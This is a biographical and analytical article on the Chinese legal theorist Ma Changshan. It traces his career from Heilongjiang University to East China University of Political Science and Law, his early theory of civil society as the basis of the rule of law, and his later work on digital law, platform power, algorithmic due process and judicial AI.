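# Ma Changshan: career and legal thought, from civil society to the digital rule of law

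## Posts, journals and honours

Ma Changshan (马长山) is a Chinese legal theorist and a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. He first wrote about the social conditions that the rule of law needs, above all a civil society strong enough to check the state. Since the late 2010s his main subject has been how data, online platforms and algorithms affect law. By the end of 2023 he was editing his university's journal, directing its institute for digital law and chairing the Shanghai Law Society's digital law association.

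A few terms recur throughout his work. The rule of law (法治, fazhi) is government under law that binds rulers as well as the ruled. In *“法治中国”建设的转向与策略* ("The turn and the strategy in building a 'rule-of-law China'"), Ma (2014) took this as the minimum for any country and added that the governed must have equal rights and freedoms. Civil society (市民社会) is the sphere of private interests, associations and public opinion, distinct from the state. The digital rule of law (数字法治) is the rule of law adapted to a society run through data, platforms and algorithms.

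### From Harbin to Shanghai

The university notices and journal bylines that document the rest of Ma's career do not give where he studied law, which degrees he took, when he began to teach or any offices he held before the 2020s. But Chinese law journals print an author's post on the first page of an article, so his own articles show some of the posts he held and when.

Ma (2001), in *市民社会与政治国家* ("Civil society and the political state"), traced the rule of law to the separation of civil society from the state. He signed the article as a professor in the law school of Heilongjiang University. The university is in Harbin, in the far north-east of China, far from the country's main centres of legal scholarship, but the article appeared in 法学研究, a leading law journal published by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The work was funded by a grant under the state's Ninth Five-Year Plan (1996–2000),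 so Ma had won national research money by the end of the 1990s or very soon after.

By the start of 2014 Ma was in Shanghai. He signed his contribution to a symposium in that year's first issue of Global Law Review (环球法律评论) as a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law. In it he discusses a decision that the Communist Party's leadership took in November 2013, so the byline must reflect his position at the turn of the year. The two bylines therefore date his move only to the twelve years or so between the two articles. In the 2014 article he also acknowledged a state grant for research on the civic culture that a rule-of-law state needs. The grant number begins with 10, which under the fund's usual numbering means an award in 2010, but he did not name the university that held it.

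He had the same professorship in 2018, when he published *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), again in 法学研究. In it, Ma (2018) argued that digital technology was forcing a deep change in law. The article is a convenient marker for his change of subject, though his interest in it probably began earlier.

Later documents still place Ma in Shanghai. *Формирование идентичности и защита прав цифрового гражданина в цифровом обществе* (Ma and Gong, 2024), a Russian-language article in the law journal of St Petersburg University, discusses the identity and rights of the "digital citizen". His co-author, Gong Nan, was at Heilongjiang University, so Ma still had at least one working tie to Harbin. The most recent document is a conference abstract on a National University of Singapore website. *A Transferable Model of Judicial Reform* presents China's experience with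 digital courts as a guide for other Asian countries and lists the Shanghai university as Ma's affiliation. The abstract is undated, but the student biography printed beneath it mentions an award from 2025.

### The posts he held in 2023

The fullest list of Ma's positions comes from university accounts of two lectures he gave in Jiangxi province in 2023. On 30 November he spoke at Nanchang University on the legal control of digital power, meaning the power that governments and platforms gain from controlling data and algorithms. The university's *Professor Ma Changshan from East China University of Political Science and Law* (2023) describes him as a professor and doctoral supervisor. The next day he lectured on the ethics of artificial intelligence at Jiangxi University of Science and Technology, whose law school added a short biography to its report, *Professor Ma Changshan, East China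 University of Political Science and Law professor* (2023).

According to that biography, he was editor-in-chief of the Journal of East China University of Political Science and Law (华东政法大学学报), a general law journal, and of a publication called Digital Law Review in English. He also directed the university's institute for digital law, for which the biography gives two different English names. The biography is in rough English and doesn't give the Chinese names of any of the posts.

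His other offices were in learned societies. He was a vice-president of the China Law Society's national association for jurisprudence, the general theory of law. The China Law Society is the official national body for legal scholars and practitioners. Ma was already a vice-president of the association when he lectured in Shanghai in March 2021, according to Tongji Law School's *Prof.MA Changshan Delivered a Lecture on Law Towards a Digital Society* (2021). He also chaired the digital law association of the Shanghai Law Society, the municipal counterpart.

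The last item on the list is a research project, "Research on legal governance system and legislative reform of digital society", of which Ma was chief expert. This is the standard title for the leader of a major project of the National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of grants for the social sciences and humanities. Major projects are the fund's largest class, and their leaders normally direct a team with several subprojects. The fund had supported him before. The civic culture grant was for a "key" project, one rank lower, and his 2018 article came out of a special grant for research on the doctrine of the Communist Party's 19th Congress, in his case on the legal side of social governance. The grant titles follow his interests fairly closely, from citizens to social governance to digital society. They also follow the state's vocabulary, which is to be expected because the fund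 publishes lists of topics it wants studied.

It is unclear whether he still held all these posts in 2026. The article with Gong and the Singapore abstract, both later than the 2023 biography, confirm only the professorship.

### Honours

Jiangxi University of Science and Technology's biography of Ma lists five state honours at the end, some translated so literally that they are hard to recognise.

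The easiest honour to identify is the special allowance of the State Council, China's cabinet. Since 1990 the government has paid it to experts it judges to have made outstanding contributions in any field, from engineering to law. The sum is modest, and recipients value the allowance mostly as a title.

Ma is also a "special professor of the Ministry of Education". This is very probably a distinguished professorship under the Changjiang (Yangtze River) Scholars Programme, which the ministry started in 1998 to fund chairs for leading academics at Chinese universities. Many biographies name only the ministry, not the programme.

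The "New Century Talent Project of millions of people" is a mistranslation of the Hundred, Thousand and Ten Thousand Talents Project (百千万人才工程). The numbers were targets for the size of each tier. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security runs the project, and a "national candidate" is someone the ministry has put on the national list.

Another honour comes from the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, which selects "cultural celebrities" together with what the translator called "Four-a-batch" talents (四个一批). The four batches are theorists, journalists, publishers, and writers and artists, and a legal philosopher would be chosen as a theorist. The remaining title, "national leader in philosophy and Social Sciences", is listed in the biography without a conferring body. It matches a category in the Ten Thousand Talents Programme (万人计划), which party and government departments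 have jointly run since 2012.

All five honours reward a career as a whole. The biography does not date them, so it is unclear whether they recognise Ma's work on civil society or his work on digital law. They do show that he has stood well with both the government and the party. In his Global Law Review article, Ma warned that public authorities lose their motive for legal reform once it begins to limit their power, and that officials and vested interests may then obstruct it together. The honours are less surprising in light of the rest of his argument, which took the party's leading position as given and favoured changes that the existing system could absorb over a radical fresh start.

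Ma probably also won a first prize in the fifth round of a national award for outstanding legal scholarship, for the book 迈向数字社会的法律 ("Law Towards a Digital Society"). The law journal editor Sun Jianwei mentions the prize in a footnote, citing a 2023 magazine article about the book, but does not name the book's author. The author is almost certainly Ma, whose 2021 lecture at Tongji had the same title and subject.

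### What an editor can do for a new field

Chinese law journals have professional editors, often senior academics, with wide discretion over subjects and authors, whereas in the United States students choose most of the articles that law reviews publish. Sun (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How law journals respond to digital law"), describes how editors have used that discretion for digital law (数字法学), the proposed discipline that studies law in a digital society. Sun is deputy editor of Oriental Law (东方法学), which the Shanghai Law Society publishes, so he has first-hand knowledge of journal editing and some interest in defending it.

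The Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index lists journals whose articles carry particular weight in Chinese academic hiring and promotion. Sun began by searching the law papers in these journals for thirteen terms, including "algorithm", "personal information", "blockchain", "robot" and "network", and counting the matches. The table gives his figures for every second year, with the number of remaining papers worked out by subtraction.

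| Year | All law papers | Digital law papers | Share | Other law papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 8,875 | 787 | 8.9% | 8,088 |
| 2018 | 7,920 | 1,063 | 13.4% | 6,857 |
| 2020 | 8,453 | 1,429 | 16.9% | 7,024 |
| 2022 | 8,526 | 1,924 | 22.6% | 6,602 |
| 2024 | 8,285 | 1,935 | 23.4% | 6,350 |

The growth is large, but the search terms are broad. "Network" alone would match many articles on online fraud or defamation by people who don't consider themselves digital lawyers. Growth had also nearly stopped by 2024. The last column may be more useful to an editor. Total output did not rise over these years, so digital subjects displaced others, and papers on everything else fell by about a fifth. Sun himself asks editors to keep pages free for traditional legal scholarship, so that "everything" does not become digital law.

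Part of this growth follows events such as new statutes and new technology, but editors also add to it by commissioning papers, grouping them by theme, and setting topics for scholars to write on. Sun compares setting topics to assigning a school essay on a given title, and gives an example from his own journal, Oriental Law. For its third issue of 2024, the journal invited young scholars who had never published there to write on humanoid robots, and divided the subject among them: whether a robot can be a legal person, what rights are at stake, who is liable for harm, and how to govern the technology. A single issue can thus give a topic an outline it previously lacked.

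Editors can also make careers by commissioning articles. An author who works on digital law for years becomes a safe choice, and each commission gives the author a reason to stay with the subject. Sun credits this cycle with producing a stable group of specialists across three generations. Younger scholars gain most, because familiarity with the technology counts for more in this field than long training under a famous teacher. Editors can choose referees with a technical background, start new journals, publish online ahead of print, and promote articles through WeChat and podcasts. Translation brings the articles to readers abroad. Of the 30 full papers in the first five 2024 issues of the English edition of China Legal Science, 11 dealt directly with digital law.

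According to Sun, a discipline needs its own problems and body of knowledge, and also organisations that produce and pass on that knowledge, such as degree programmes, research teams and learned societies. Ma's posts in 2023 covered most of these organisational needs. He edited two publications, ran an institute, chaired a local association, supervised doctoral students and led a state-funded team. In his lecture at Jiangxi University of Science and Technology, he also called for faster reform of legal education, to train lawyers who can handle the data problems of a digital society. The general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council have also named digital law as an emerging discipline that universities should develop more quickly.

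Sun sees a drawback in this much support. Editors want citations and authors need publications, so both crowd into topical subjects. The typical paper takes a new technology, lists its risks and proposes a response to each. In the worst papers, he finds, the list is assembled from earlier debates about older technology, and the proposals are too vague to apply. Song and Zhao (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, a review of six years of Chinese research in the field, are more favourable overall and credit digital law with renewing legal scholarship from basic concepts to court practice. But they also report the criticism that it produces an "academic bubble", and trace that criticism to neglect of basic legal theory. If they are right, the field particularly needs editors with a background in general jurisprudence, such as Ma, who worked in that subject long before he wrote about algorithms.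 But someone who edits the journals, chairs the association and leads the grant also has a stake in the field's growth, and a rising number of papers is weak evidence of the field's quality when the same people help to commission them.

How Ma has handled this as an editor is mostly undocumented. Sun neither names him nor discusses his journal, but he opens by citing four articles in his footnotes as examples of large-scale argument about what digital law is. Three of them come from the fourth issue of 2024 of the Journal of East China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Zhijian's "Digital law has really arrived" (数字法学真的来了) reads as a reply to Song Weizhi's "Has digital law really arrived?" (数字法学真的来了吗?), published in another law journal earlier that year. The other two, by Zhao Jingwu and Li Hongtao, concern the concept of digital law and its place in legal culture. Three papers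 on so narrow a question in one issue look like a planned group of the kind Sun describes, and Ma had been the journal's editor-in-chief only months before. There is no record of whether he commissioned them.

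## Civil society as the basis of the rule of law

The general jurisprudence that Ma brought to digital law goes back to a puzzle of the 1990s, when China was passing statutes quickly but the authority of law was not keeping pace. To explain this, Ma (1996), then an associate professor at Heilongjiang University, argued in *公民意识* ("Civic consciousness"), an article in 法学研究, that the rule of law needs both formal institutions and an informal element, and that in China the informal element lagged far behind.

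The formal institutions are democracy and the market economy. Both turn power into rights. Owners and voters take over decisions that rulers once made about what people could produce, sell or own, and who would govern them. The rights of many people together can hold a limited government in check. Law then gives both institutions a settled form.

The informal element is civic consciousness (公民意识), which combines the citizen's wish for freedom and rights with rational self-restraint. Ma took from Max Weber the idea that a system of rule depends on the people it governs believing it is legitimate. Older states drew that belief from religion and backed it with force. A modern legal order has to rest on reasons that free people can accept for themselves, and Ma thought it could not function without that acceptance.

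Ma divided civic consciousness into three layers. The core is a judgement about what is reasonable, chiefly whether a society divides power and rights fairly. In the second layer, citizens measure existing institutions against this standard and accept them as legitimate if they meet it. The outer layer is active respect for law: defending it against officials who abuse it, asserting one's own rights, and performing duties without compulsion. Obedience therefore depends on how citizens judge their institutions. Aristotle held that the laws people obey should themselves be good, and Ma inferred from this that disobeying a bad law can be justified.

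But he did not apply this test to China. He wrote that under socialism the interests of the state and the people are fundamentally the same, so socialist institutions already enjoy public acceptance. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which describes citizens who find the law alien and evade it. The most charitable reading is that he meant socialist law deserves acceptance in principle but had not yet gained it in practice. Even then, he asserted the principle without arguing for it.

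Ma attributed weak civic consciousness partly to inherited ideas. He argued that Confucian ethics led people to misread statutes written for a market economy, and that a long habit of treating law as the ruler's tool made them tolerate abuses of power and neglect their own rights. He also blamed socialist political education, which had taught people to see themselves as the "masters" (主人) of the country more than as citizens. In his account, masters judge the law from above, by political standards, and may think of it as a weapon against enemies. When a reform leaves them worse off, they discover that they are only citizens and resent the law as an imposition. This explanation is plausible, but Ma offered no survey or case study to support it.

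His proposed remedies included legal education that taught more than obedience, extra training for officials on the authority of law, and support for civil society, which he called the soil of civic consciousness.

### Four links between civil society and law

Five years later, in a 2001 article, Ma made the social basis of the rule of law his main subject. He accepted that the rule of law in the West had many causes, including religion, rational culture and the revolt of the urban middle class, but argued that the separation of civil society from the state and the continuing interplay between the two underlay them all. Four links connect this interplay to the rule of law.

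Ma starts from the claim that once people are free to pursue private ends, their interests conflict with one another and with the general interest that the state is supposed to serve. Private demands and public power both tend to grow. Religion, morality and custom can no longer settle these conflicts, so everyone needs a general law that has authority over all parties, including the government.

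To explain why a government would submit to the supreme law that a society might need, Ma turns to the many separate rights that people hold in civil society. Individual rights take decisions away from officials. Associations compete with the state for influence. Public opinion, which Ma describes in terms borrowed from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, determines whether a government counts as legitimate.

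An invented example shows how the associations are supposed to work. Suppose a city government wants to clear a street of workshops. If each owner faces the city alone, officials can buy off one and threaten another, and they have little reason to bind themselves by rules. If the owners have a trade association with money and a lawyer, and the neighbours, who want less noise, have an association too, the city can still act, but it will find it harder. The owners cannot dictate terms either, because the neighbours can oppose them. Ma draws on the American political scientist Robert Dahl to argue that control from above is harder when resources are scattered, and harder still when weak groups pool theirs.

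No one knows who will have the upper hand in the next dispute, so a published rule on hearings and compensation becomes everyone's second-best choice. Each side accepts limits because the same limits bind the others. The city can plan its projects, the owners know the minimum compensation they will receive, and the neighbours get a hearing.

The mechanism is believable, but it requires a rough balance of strength between organised groups and the state. If the city can dissolve the trade association or choose its chairman, the association can no longer protect the owners from the city. Organised groups may also make private deals that harm unorganised people, such as the workers who rent rooms above the workshops. Ma says that plural rights do not guarantee that power will serve freedom, and he adds the separation of powers within the state as another safeguard. This is sensible, but it means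 that civil society alone cannot produce the rule of law.

The third link is the making of rules. Bargaining and conflict among interests create new norms, because people who pursue their own advantage without restraint end up frustrating one another. Ma draws on sociologists including Émile Durkheim, who observed that contracts work only where law and custom already support them, and Georg Simmel, who saw conflict as a source of new rules. In this view, state law should respond to the order society has worked out for itself.

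The last step in the argument is civic consciousness. People belong both to a state, where they take part in politics and learn public responsibility, and to civil society, where they defend private rights and learn self-restraint. Someone used to both roles will press for limits on power and follow the rules even when they are inconvenient.

Ma also discusses the "boundaries" of the rule of law, which the article's subtitle mentions alongside its basis. He places them at the points where either the state or civil society overwhelms the other. The minimal state of early capitalism gave private interests so much freedom that inequality grew. The welfare state that followed corrected some of this, but became paternalistic and restricted the independence it was meant to support. Ma thought Habermas came closest to a solution because he saw that people need secure private lives to take part in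 politics, and need to take part in politics to decide what those private lives require.

### East, West and the prescription for China

Ma supports this argument with a broad history of state and society. In his account, the two were merged in the Greek city-state, while in Rome the state acted as society's guardian. Medieval lordship made private life political, but kings, nobles, the church and the towns kept one another in check, and feudal ties were partly contractual. Townspeople could therefore ally with kings against the church and the nobility, and civil society eventually became independent.

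Ma argues that in the East the state absorbed society from the start and kept control of it. He applies this to India, China, Persia, Turkey, the Arab countries and the Slavs. Their rulers controlled the basic means of production and demanded uniform belief, and their cities had no political privileges or armed citizenry. He calls this pattern "oriental despotism", a term taken partly from the historian Karl Wittfogel, and thinks it helped to hold these countries back.

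This is the weakest part of the article. Ma covers half a dozen civilisations in about a page and relies heavily on Weber, Wittfogel and the nineteenth-century French historian François Guizot. In late imperial China, guilds, lineages and charities managed much of local life, and historians outside China were already arguing over whether these amounted to a civil society. Ma also quotes the German constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, who sees the division between state and society as a product of constitutional history that does not hold in every age. Yet Ma then treats the same division as central to all human history.

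The four links describe a mechanism, so they could hold without this history, but the prescription for China depends on it more. Ma wanted "small government, big society": independent associations, a state whose authority rests on good law, and official rules responsive to those society makes for itself. Civic consciousness would need "cultural hegemony", a term associated with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci for a world view that people come to accept as common sense. Ma contrasted this with the view of the legal scholar Su Li, who looked for the foundations of Chinese law in "native resources" such as local custom. Ma saw some value in that, but feared that relying on it too much would bring back older forms of rule and lead people to mistake any kind of order for the rule of law.

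Liu Wanghong's *国家与社会* ("State and society"), published in the same journal a year later (2002), describes the Western separation of state and society as growing out of market exchange rather than political design. If Liu is right, Ma's prescription faces a difficulty, because China has no model for creating the separation by policy. The state would have to help build a check on its own power, and Ma's theory gives it little reason to do so.

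### Objections to the theory

Ma briefly acknowledges some criticism of civil society theory. He cites an essay by Michael Foley and Bob Edwards on the "paradox of civil society" but does not set out its argument that associations strong enough to resist a tyrant may also be strong enough to undermine a democracy. He concedes that Western writers on interest-group bargaining are somewhat idealistic. He also says that religion, custom, history and national character influence the rule of law, but still calls the relation between state and civil society the fundamental factor. He does not explain in the article how one could test that ranking.

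Published replies that name Ma's two articles are hard to find, but other Chinese writers criticized premises he shared. In *市场经济与公民社会的关系* ("The relationship between the market economy and civil society"), Tao Chuanjin rejects the optimistic view that markets naturally foster civil society. Tao argues that markets and associations may follow different logics, and that a market can itself harm civil society. This argument bears directly on Ma's 1996 article, where he treats the market as one of the forces that break up power. Ma knew that theorists disagreed over whether the economy belongs inside civil society at all, but he did not pursue the question. In the case of the workshops, a property developer would also be a private party, and possibly a stronger one than the city.

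Others doubted that the concept suits China. Tu Shaobin (2008), in *論憲政主義語境下的公民主體性* ("On civic subjectivity in the context of constitutionalism"), reports the complaint that dividing state from civil society forces Chinese reality to fit Western theory. Tu still credits the division with drawing attention to change from below. Liu takes a middle position, arguing that a concept's Western origin neither qualifies nor disqualifies it and that scholars have to check whether it describes Chinese conditions. Ma's early articles contain little such checking.

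The most hostile criticism was political. *学者批"公民社会"概念* ("Scholar criticises the concept of 'civil society'"), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, calls civil society a crude myth invented by neoliberals and proposes instead a "people's society", a political community with working people at its centre. Ma had worried in 1996 that the language of "the people" was displacing the idea of the citizen, so the disagreement is about more than definitions. The article fairly points out, however, that the benefits theorists attribute to civil society may not exist and have to be demonstrated.

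### The books and the record of associations

Ma developed the theory in two books. *国家、市民社会与法治* ("State, civil society and the rule of law") covers the same topics as the 2001 article, and the Commercial Press in Beijing probably published it in 2002. *法治进程中的"民间治理"* ("Non-state governance in the progress of the rule of law") examines the relation between non-state organisations and legal order. Law Press in Beijing published it in May 2006, according to the library catalogue of the Communication University of China. It has five chapters and 237 pages, about a quarter of which are appendices.

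Two articles show how he reached this narrower subject. In *全球社团革命与当代法治秩序变革* ("The global associational revolution and change in the contemporary legal order"), Ma (2003) cited estimates that non-profit organisations accounted for an average of 4.6% of a country's GDP and 5% of its non-farm employment. He expected Chinese associations to help spread power more widely and keep society stable during the move to a market economy. In *NGO的民间治理与转型期的法治秩序* ("Non-state governance by NGOs and legal order in a period of transition"), Ma (2005) explained that associations might do this by providing places for dialogue, building trust among citizens, sustaining public debate and letting rules grow from practice. He also recognised that the order created by NGOs could support state law, conflict with it or collude with it.

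Guo Daohui, another legal scholar, had argued since 1994 that "social power" should check state power. In *社會權力：國家法治的支點* ("Social power: the fulcrum of the rule of law"), a review of Guo's 2009 book, Liu Lianjun (2011) explains social power as the influence that people and organisations gain from the resources they control. Ma usually writes of society's rights rather than its power. Guo's term makes it easier to see that the media, religious bodies and interest groups may need checks too.

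In *从国家构建到共建共享的法治转向* ("From state construction to a jointly built and shared rule of law"), Ma (2017) found that Chinese associations had been functionally "absent" from almost forty years of legal reform. The state had directed the process, regulators had tried with little success to have "society manage society", and the associations' own efforts had been weak. By his own account, the second of the four links had hardly operated in China. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a weak rule of law where associations are weak. But the result falls short of the hopes of 2003, and it suggests that market reform alone does not produce a civil society able to check the state.

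### Statutes as an end in themselves

Ma's 2014 essay in Global Law Review applies the theory to 35 years of reform. China's leaders had already announced that the country's system of laws was complete. Ma objected that building the system had become a goal in itself and a way to show political achievement, while many of the laws were not put into practice.

Some of the statutes also did harm, because local governments and ministries had written their own interests into them. In his example, officials who feared lawsuits over particular demolition decisions turned the policy behind those decisions into a regulation. Chinese courts at the time did not hear suits against regulations, so officials could avoid legal control by making law. He warned that without a sufficient supply of justice, devotion to statutes could turn into "legal despotism".

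He also criticised Chinese lawmakers for copying foreign rules, and scholars for treating Western theory as unquestionable. The second criticism partly applies to his own earlier work. The 2001 article has 214 footnotes, most of them to foreign authors, and very little about how any Chinese association behaved.

As a remedy, Ma proposed that state and society drive reform together, and he later added online platforms as a third party. He welcomed the party leadership's plan for "negative lists", which specify what is forbidden and allow everything else, and called them a "liberal razor" for trimming public power. He wanted the rules of trade bodies, residents' groups and villages to work alongside state law. He also wanted courts to decide cases without political interference, though still under the party's leadership.

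The essay also returns to the "masters" of 1996. Ma still thought that the political language of "the people" and "the masses" had left Chinese citizens unprepared for their role, but he now gave more weight to what the state had withheld from them. Household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence, divided citizens into unequal classes, and rights in employment and schooling were also unequal. People with grievances had few ways to raise them. Some protests turned angry and confrontational as a result, and the law came to look like one more restraint.

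## The turn to digital law and the control of algorithms

Ma opens his 2018 article on the "intelligent internet" with technology and does not explain why he, a theorist of civil society, had taken up the subject. His grant for work on social governance partly explains it. The grant's title describes such governance as jointly built, jointly run and shared. This is party vocabulary, but Ma had used nearly the same words in the title of his 2017 article on the weakness of Chinese associations. Judging by these titles, his work on algorithms began as a continuation of his work on who makes rules besides the state.

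The absence of associations that Ma found in 2017 suggests a further reason for his turn to digital law, though this is an inference. Online platforms were making rules on a large scale outside the Chinese state. By his account, companies such as Taobao, JD.com and Tencent were handling hundreds of thousands of disputes a year.

Ma was also early to study digital law. Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, date Chinese legal scholars' interest in algorithmic power to 2018. Song and Zhao say the first phase of digital law research was mostly about intelligent courts, at a time when China was reforming its judiciary. Ma's book on the subject, *Law Towards a Digital Society*, probably appeared in 2021.

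### Old rules, new dealings

Ma defines the intelligent internet as a network that links smart devices, people and cloud services, and that collects, analyses and applies the information passing between them. Farming and industry extended what people could do in physical space. The internet added a virtual space, and most of life now takes place in both at once. Machines that learn have begun to work alongside people and are no longer just tools. Algorithms use the data people produce all day, and they increasingly shape what people see, pay and choose.

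Most existing law dates from an industrial economy, and Ma reviews its branches to show where it no longer fits. When large companies fought over user data, private law did not clearly establish who owned it, so courts mostly treated the disputes as unfair competition or trade secret cases. Criminal courts could punish the theft of a player's in-game equipment only as a computer offence. Administrative law required platforms to verify users' identities and check what they posted, which gave private companies something like the power to legislate, police and judge. Courts divide cases by territory, which works badly for online fraud. The new internet court in Hangzhou still lacked clear duties.

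His main criminal example is Kuaibo, a company whose video player let users share files directly with one another, while its own servers kept copies of popular files. In 2016 a Beijing court convicted the company and its managers of spreading obscene material for profit. Ma objects that the judges distinguished the sharing from the storage but did not assess them separately, and so never considered whether the sharing function was neutral. He adds that the court regulated only the results of the software, holding the company liable in the hope that it would clean up its service but leaving it in control of the design. The first objection is stronger for the sharing than for the storage, since Kuaibo ran the servers itself.

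Ma expects three new ideas of justice to arise from such conflicts. Data justice concerns who may hold and use data. Code justice concerns whose preferences programmers write into software. Algorithmic justice concerns whether automated decisions are fair and open to inspection. He gives the example of ride-hailing apps that quote higher prices to big spenders and make low spenders less likely to get a car.

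Ride-hailing also shows that software can change legal relations before any legislature acts. Unlicensed taxis became respectable once they worked through an app. Surge pricing replaced fixed fares, and passengers using the app got priority over those hailing a taxi at the kerb. The rights and duties in the taxi rules had changed even though no one had repealed the rules, and the government had to catch up.

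Legal acts also become harder to interpret. During the November shopping festival, traders filled their online baskets with large quantities of a rival's goods, then removed them. Each click is lawful and looks like ordinary shopping. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the victim might sue the manufacturer, the software company, the programmers and the owner, and still find that none of them is responsible. Ma thought intelligent robots would inevitably become legal subjects.

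The article catalogues the problems well, but its evidence is uneven. Many of its 93 notes cite translated popular books on technology. Ma relies on one of these books for the claim that face recognition works better on non-white than on white faces. The best-known tests of commercial systems have found the opposite.

### Three parties instead of two

In 2001 Ma described two parties, the state and civil society. In 2018 he described three: the state, which holds public power; the platforms, which hold private power; and everyone else, who hold private rights. Any two can combine against the third. The state and citizens may join to restrain monopolies. Platforms and citizens may join to resist taxes or heavy regulation. The state and platforms may join, in the name of growth and stability, to keep private rights from expanding or being abused.

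Ma describes all three alliances in the same neutral tone. Under his earlier theory, the last is the dangerous one because it leaves citizens without a counterweight.

Associations have nearly disappeared from Ma's account. He now sees users as scattered and fragmented, and he gives part of the associations' former role to the platforms, which he expects to pass complaints up to regulators and to restrain the growth of state power. It is doubtful that platforms can restrain the state. In 2021, Chinese regulators showed how little a platform can resist them when they fined Alibaba, Taobao's owner, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position.

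### Law as code

Ma wants lawmakers to stop treating internet law as a separate field. Most dealings now mix online and offline elements, so he proposes a single body of law with digital concepts built into its ordinary rules. Lawmakers would develop it gradually through experiment.

His boldest proposal is regulation through code. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig had argued that code is law, meaning that software limits what users can do much as a statute does. Ma reverses the idea and suggests that the state should write legal rules into software, so that making, applying and enforcing a rule become a single step. For example, a car's software could prevent the driver from exceeding the speed limit.

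That also makes mistakes dangerous, as Ma shows with a case from Colorado. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers from private companies who did not know the field put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system, changing the effect of the law for thousands of people. An error in the code applies to every applicant until someone notices it, whereas a caseworker who misreads a regulation harms only the people on her own list. Applicants who look up the statute will not find the rule that the computer used.

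Ma concedes that coded rules can be opaque, inaccurate and hard to review, but calls the trend towards them unstoppable. He says the United States has had good results with this approach, although this failure is the only American programme he describes in any detail. He also mentions a New York City proposal for openness, explanation and remedies in automated decisions, but two years later he reported that the city's effort had produced no results.

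His other proposals rely heavily on the platforms. He argued that they should write detailed rules for their own markets, while the state should give general direction and punish abuse afterwards instead of trying to prevent it. Ma had cited online peer-to-peer lending as a welcome innovation that would have been unlawful offline, but many Chinese lending platforms collapsed that same summer, and regulators had closed the industry down by the end of 2020. He allowed for earlier intervention in high-risk fields but did not say how regulators should recognise such a field in time. He also wanted audits of algorithms and advance checks on the programs inside intelligent robots.

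### Digital power and due process

In his 2023 lecture on digital power at Nanchang University, Ma argued that power tends to expand behind technology that looks flat and decentralised. He kept the three-way structure of 2018, in which platforms now serve as "public infrastructure" and as "gatekeepers". He wanted digital due process for automated decisions by agencies, courts and platforms. Its main elements are openness about the algorithm, an explanation of its results and accountability for them.

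The reasoning behind this goes back to *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The reshaping effects of judicial AI and their limits"), in which Ma (2020) classed algorithmic decisions, such as account bans, as a new form of power. These decisions allocate resources and control behaviour, but the people affected often cannot see the rule, question it or obtain a remedy.

A hypothetical courier's delivery platform locks her account because its software has flagged her trips as fake. Currently, she gets an automated message that she has broken the rules, and if she replies, she gets another. Openness would require the platform to tell couriers in advance what it counts as a fake trip. An explanation of which trips were flagged would let her answer that she had stood still for twenty minutes because a lift was broken. Accountability would require someone at the platform to reconsider the decision and compensate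 her for lost earnings if the software was wrong.

Ma and Gong argue that a platform's bans rest on its contract with the user but also have effects like those of public law, so platforms should be subject to both public and private law. This is a sensible answer to a company that treats a ban as a private matter.

But a fair procedure can still enforce a bad rule. Sun and Xiao object that lawyers who reduce algorithmic power to a question of due process ignore whether anyone should use an algorithm at all. Engineers can make a surveillance system accurate and transparent, but they cannot decide which street corner the police should watch. The courier's platform could likewise explain every suspension and still enforce delivery times that no one can meet safely. The university's account of the lecture overstates what due process can do when it says that it can "effectively solve" the problem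 of the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions. Ma also proposed other remedies, including digital human rights and training in the skills that citizens need online.

Those skills matter more in the article with Gong, which takes up the citizen of Ma's early work again, this time in digital form. Ma and Gong describe the "digital citizen" as a person's active but distorted image in data. One person may have several such images, held by different companies and agencies, and cannot fully see or control any of them. The images remain after the person has logged off. Ma and Gong mainly object to the exclusion of digital citizens, whom platforms push to the margins and algorithms leave out of decisions. They propose legal recognition of digital identity, a share in governance and better digital education. Ma, who in 1996 put much of the blame on citizens' own habits of mind, now puts more of it on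 the design of the systems they have to use.

His scheme still classifies power by whether its owner is public or private. Zhou and Huang (2026), in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("The 'third realm' attribute of digital power"), reject this approach, though they do not discuss Ma. They argue that digital power often has no identifiable holder who gives orders. In their example, a face-recognition gate at a housing estate restricts entry for homeowners who have not paid their management fees. They hold that the technical system itself exercises the power there, not the government or the management company. They place such power in a "third realm" between public and private. The term comes from the historian Philip Huang, who used it for the space between informal community and formal court where most people under the Qing dynasty dealt with the state.

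The gate is a poor example for Zhou and Huang, because somebody connected it to the fee records, and a judge who wants to help a locked-out owner needs to know who. Trending lists on social media support their argument better, since user behaviour, the content itself and official policy together produce a ranking that no one person chose. Zhou and Huang concede that their label for digital power, "intermediate power", is descriptive and does not directly alter anyone's rights or duties. Ma's division is cruder, but it at least keeps attention on who the defendant would be. Zhou and Huang's suggested method would improve on Ma's, though. Researchers would follow a decision from data collection through training and output to feedback, find the points where power concentrates, and test them against legal standards such as proportionality and due process.

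### Algorithms in the courtroom

Ma's most detailed study of automated decisions concerns judges. In the 2020 article, he starts from Franz Kafka's story of a man who waits all his life at the door of the law and never gets in. Reformers had tried to widen access to justice through legal aid, public interest litigation and alternatives to trial, but these were expensive. Ma thought technology could do more by letting people file a case, follow its progress and attend hearings from anywhere, which he called "visible justice". In 2019, 97.8% of Chinese courts accepted online filing and 58.2% could hold hearings online.

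Ma describes at length Shanghai's "206 system" for criminal cases. When police want to arrest a suspect, it lists missing or flawed evidence. It shows prosecutors how often similar cases go to trial. It then compares a judge's draft decision with earlier decisions by the same court and the court above. A judge who insists on an unusual result can keep it, but the system sends the draft to the head of the division for discussion. The sentencing model for theft was trained on 300,000 cases. Ma likens this to pooling the wisdom of all the judges who decided them.

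He also noticed that such tools extend the courts' reach. One method of serving documents locks the recipient's phone until they read the message. This is effective, but people also use their phones to pay for things and talk to others, so the court briefly cuts off much more than it needs to. Court officials and technicians write most of the code, with few lawyers or members of the public involved, and Ma expected them to favour the courts' own convenience.

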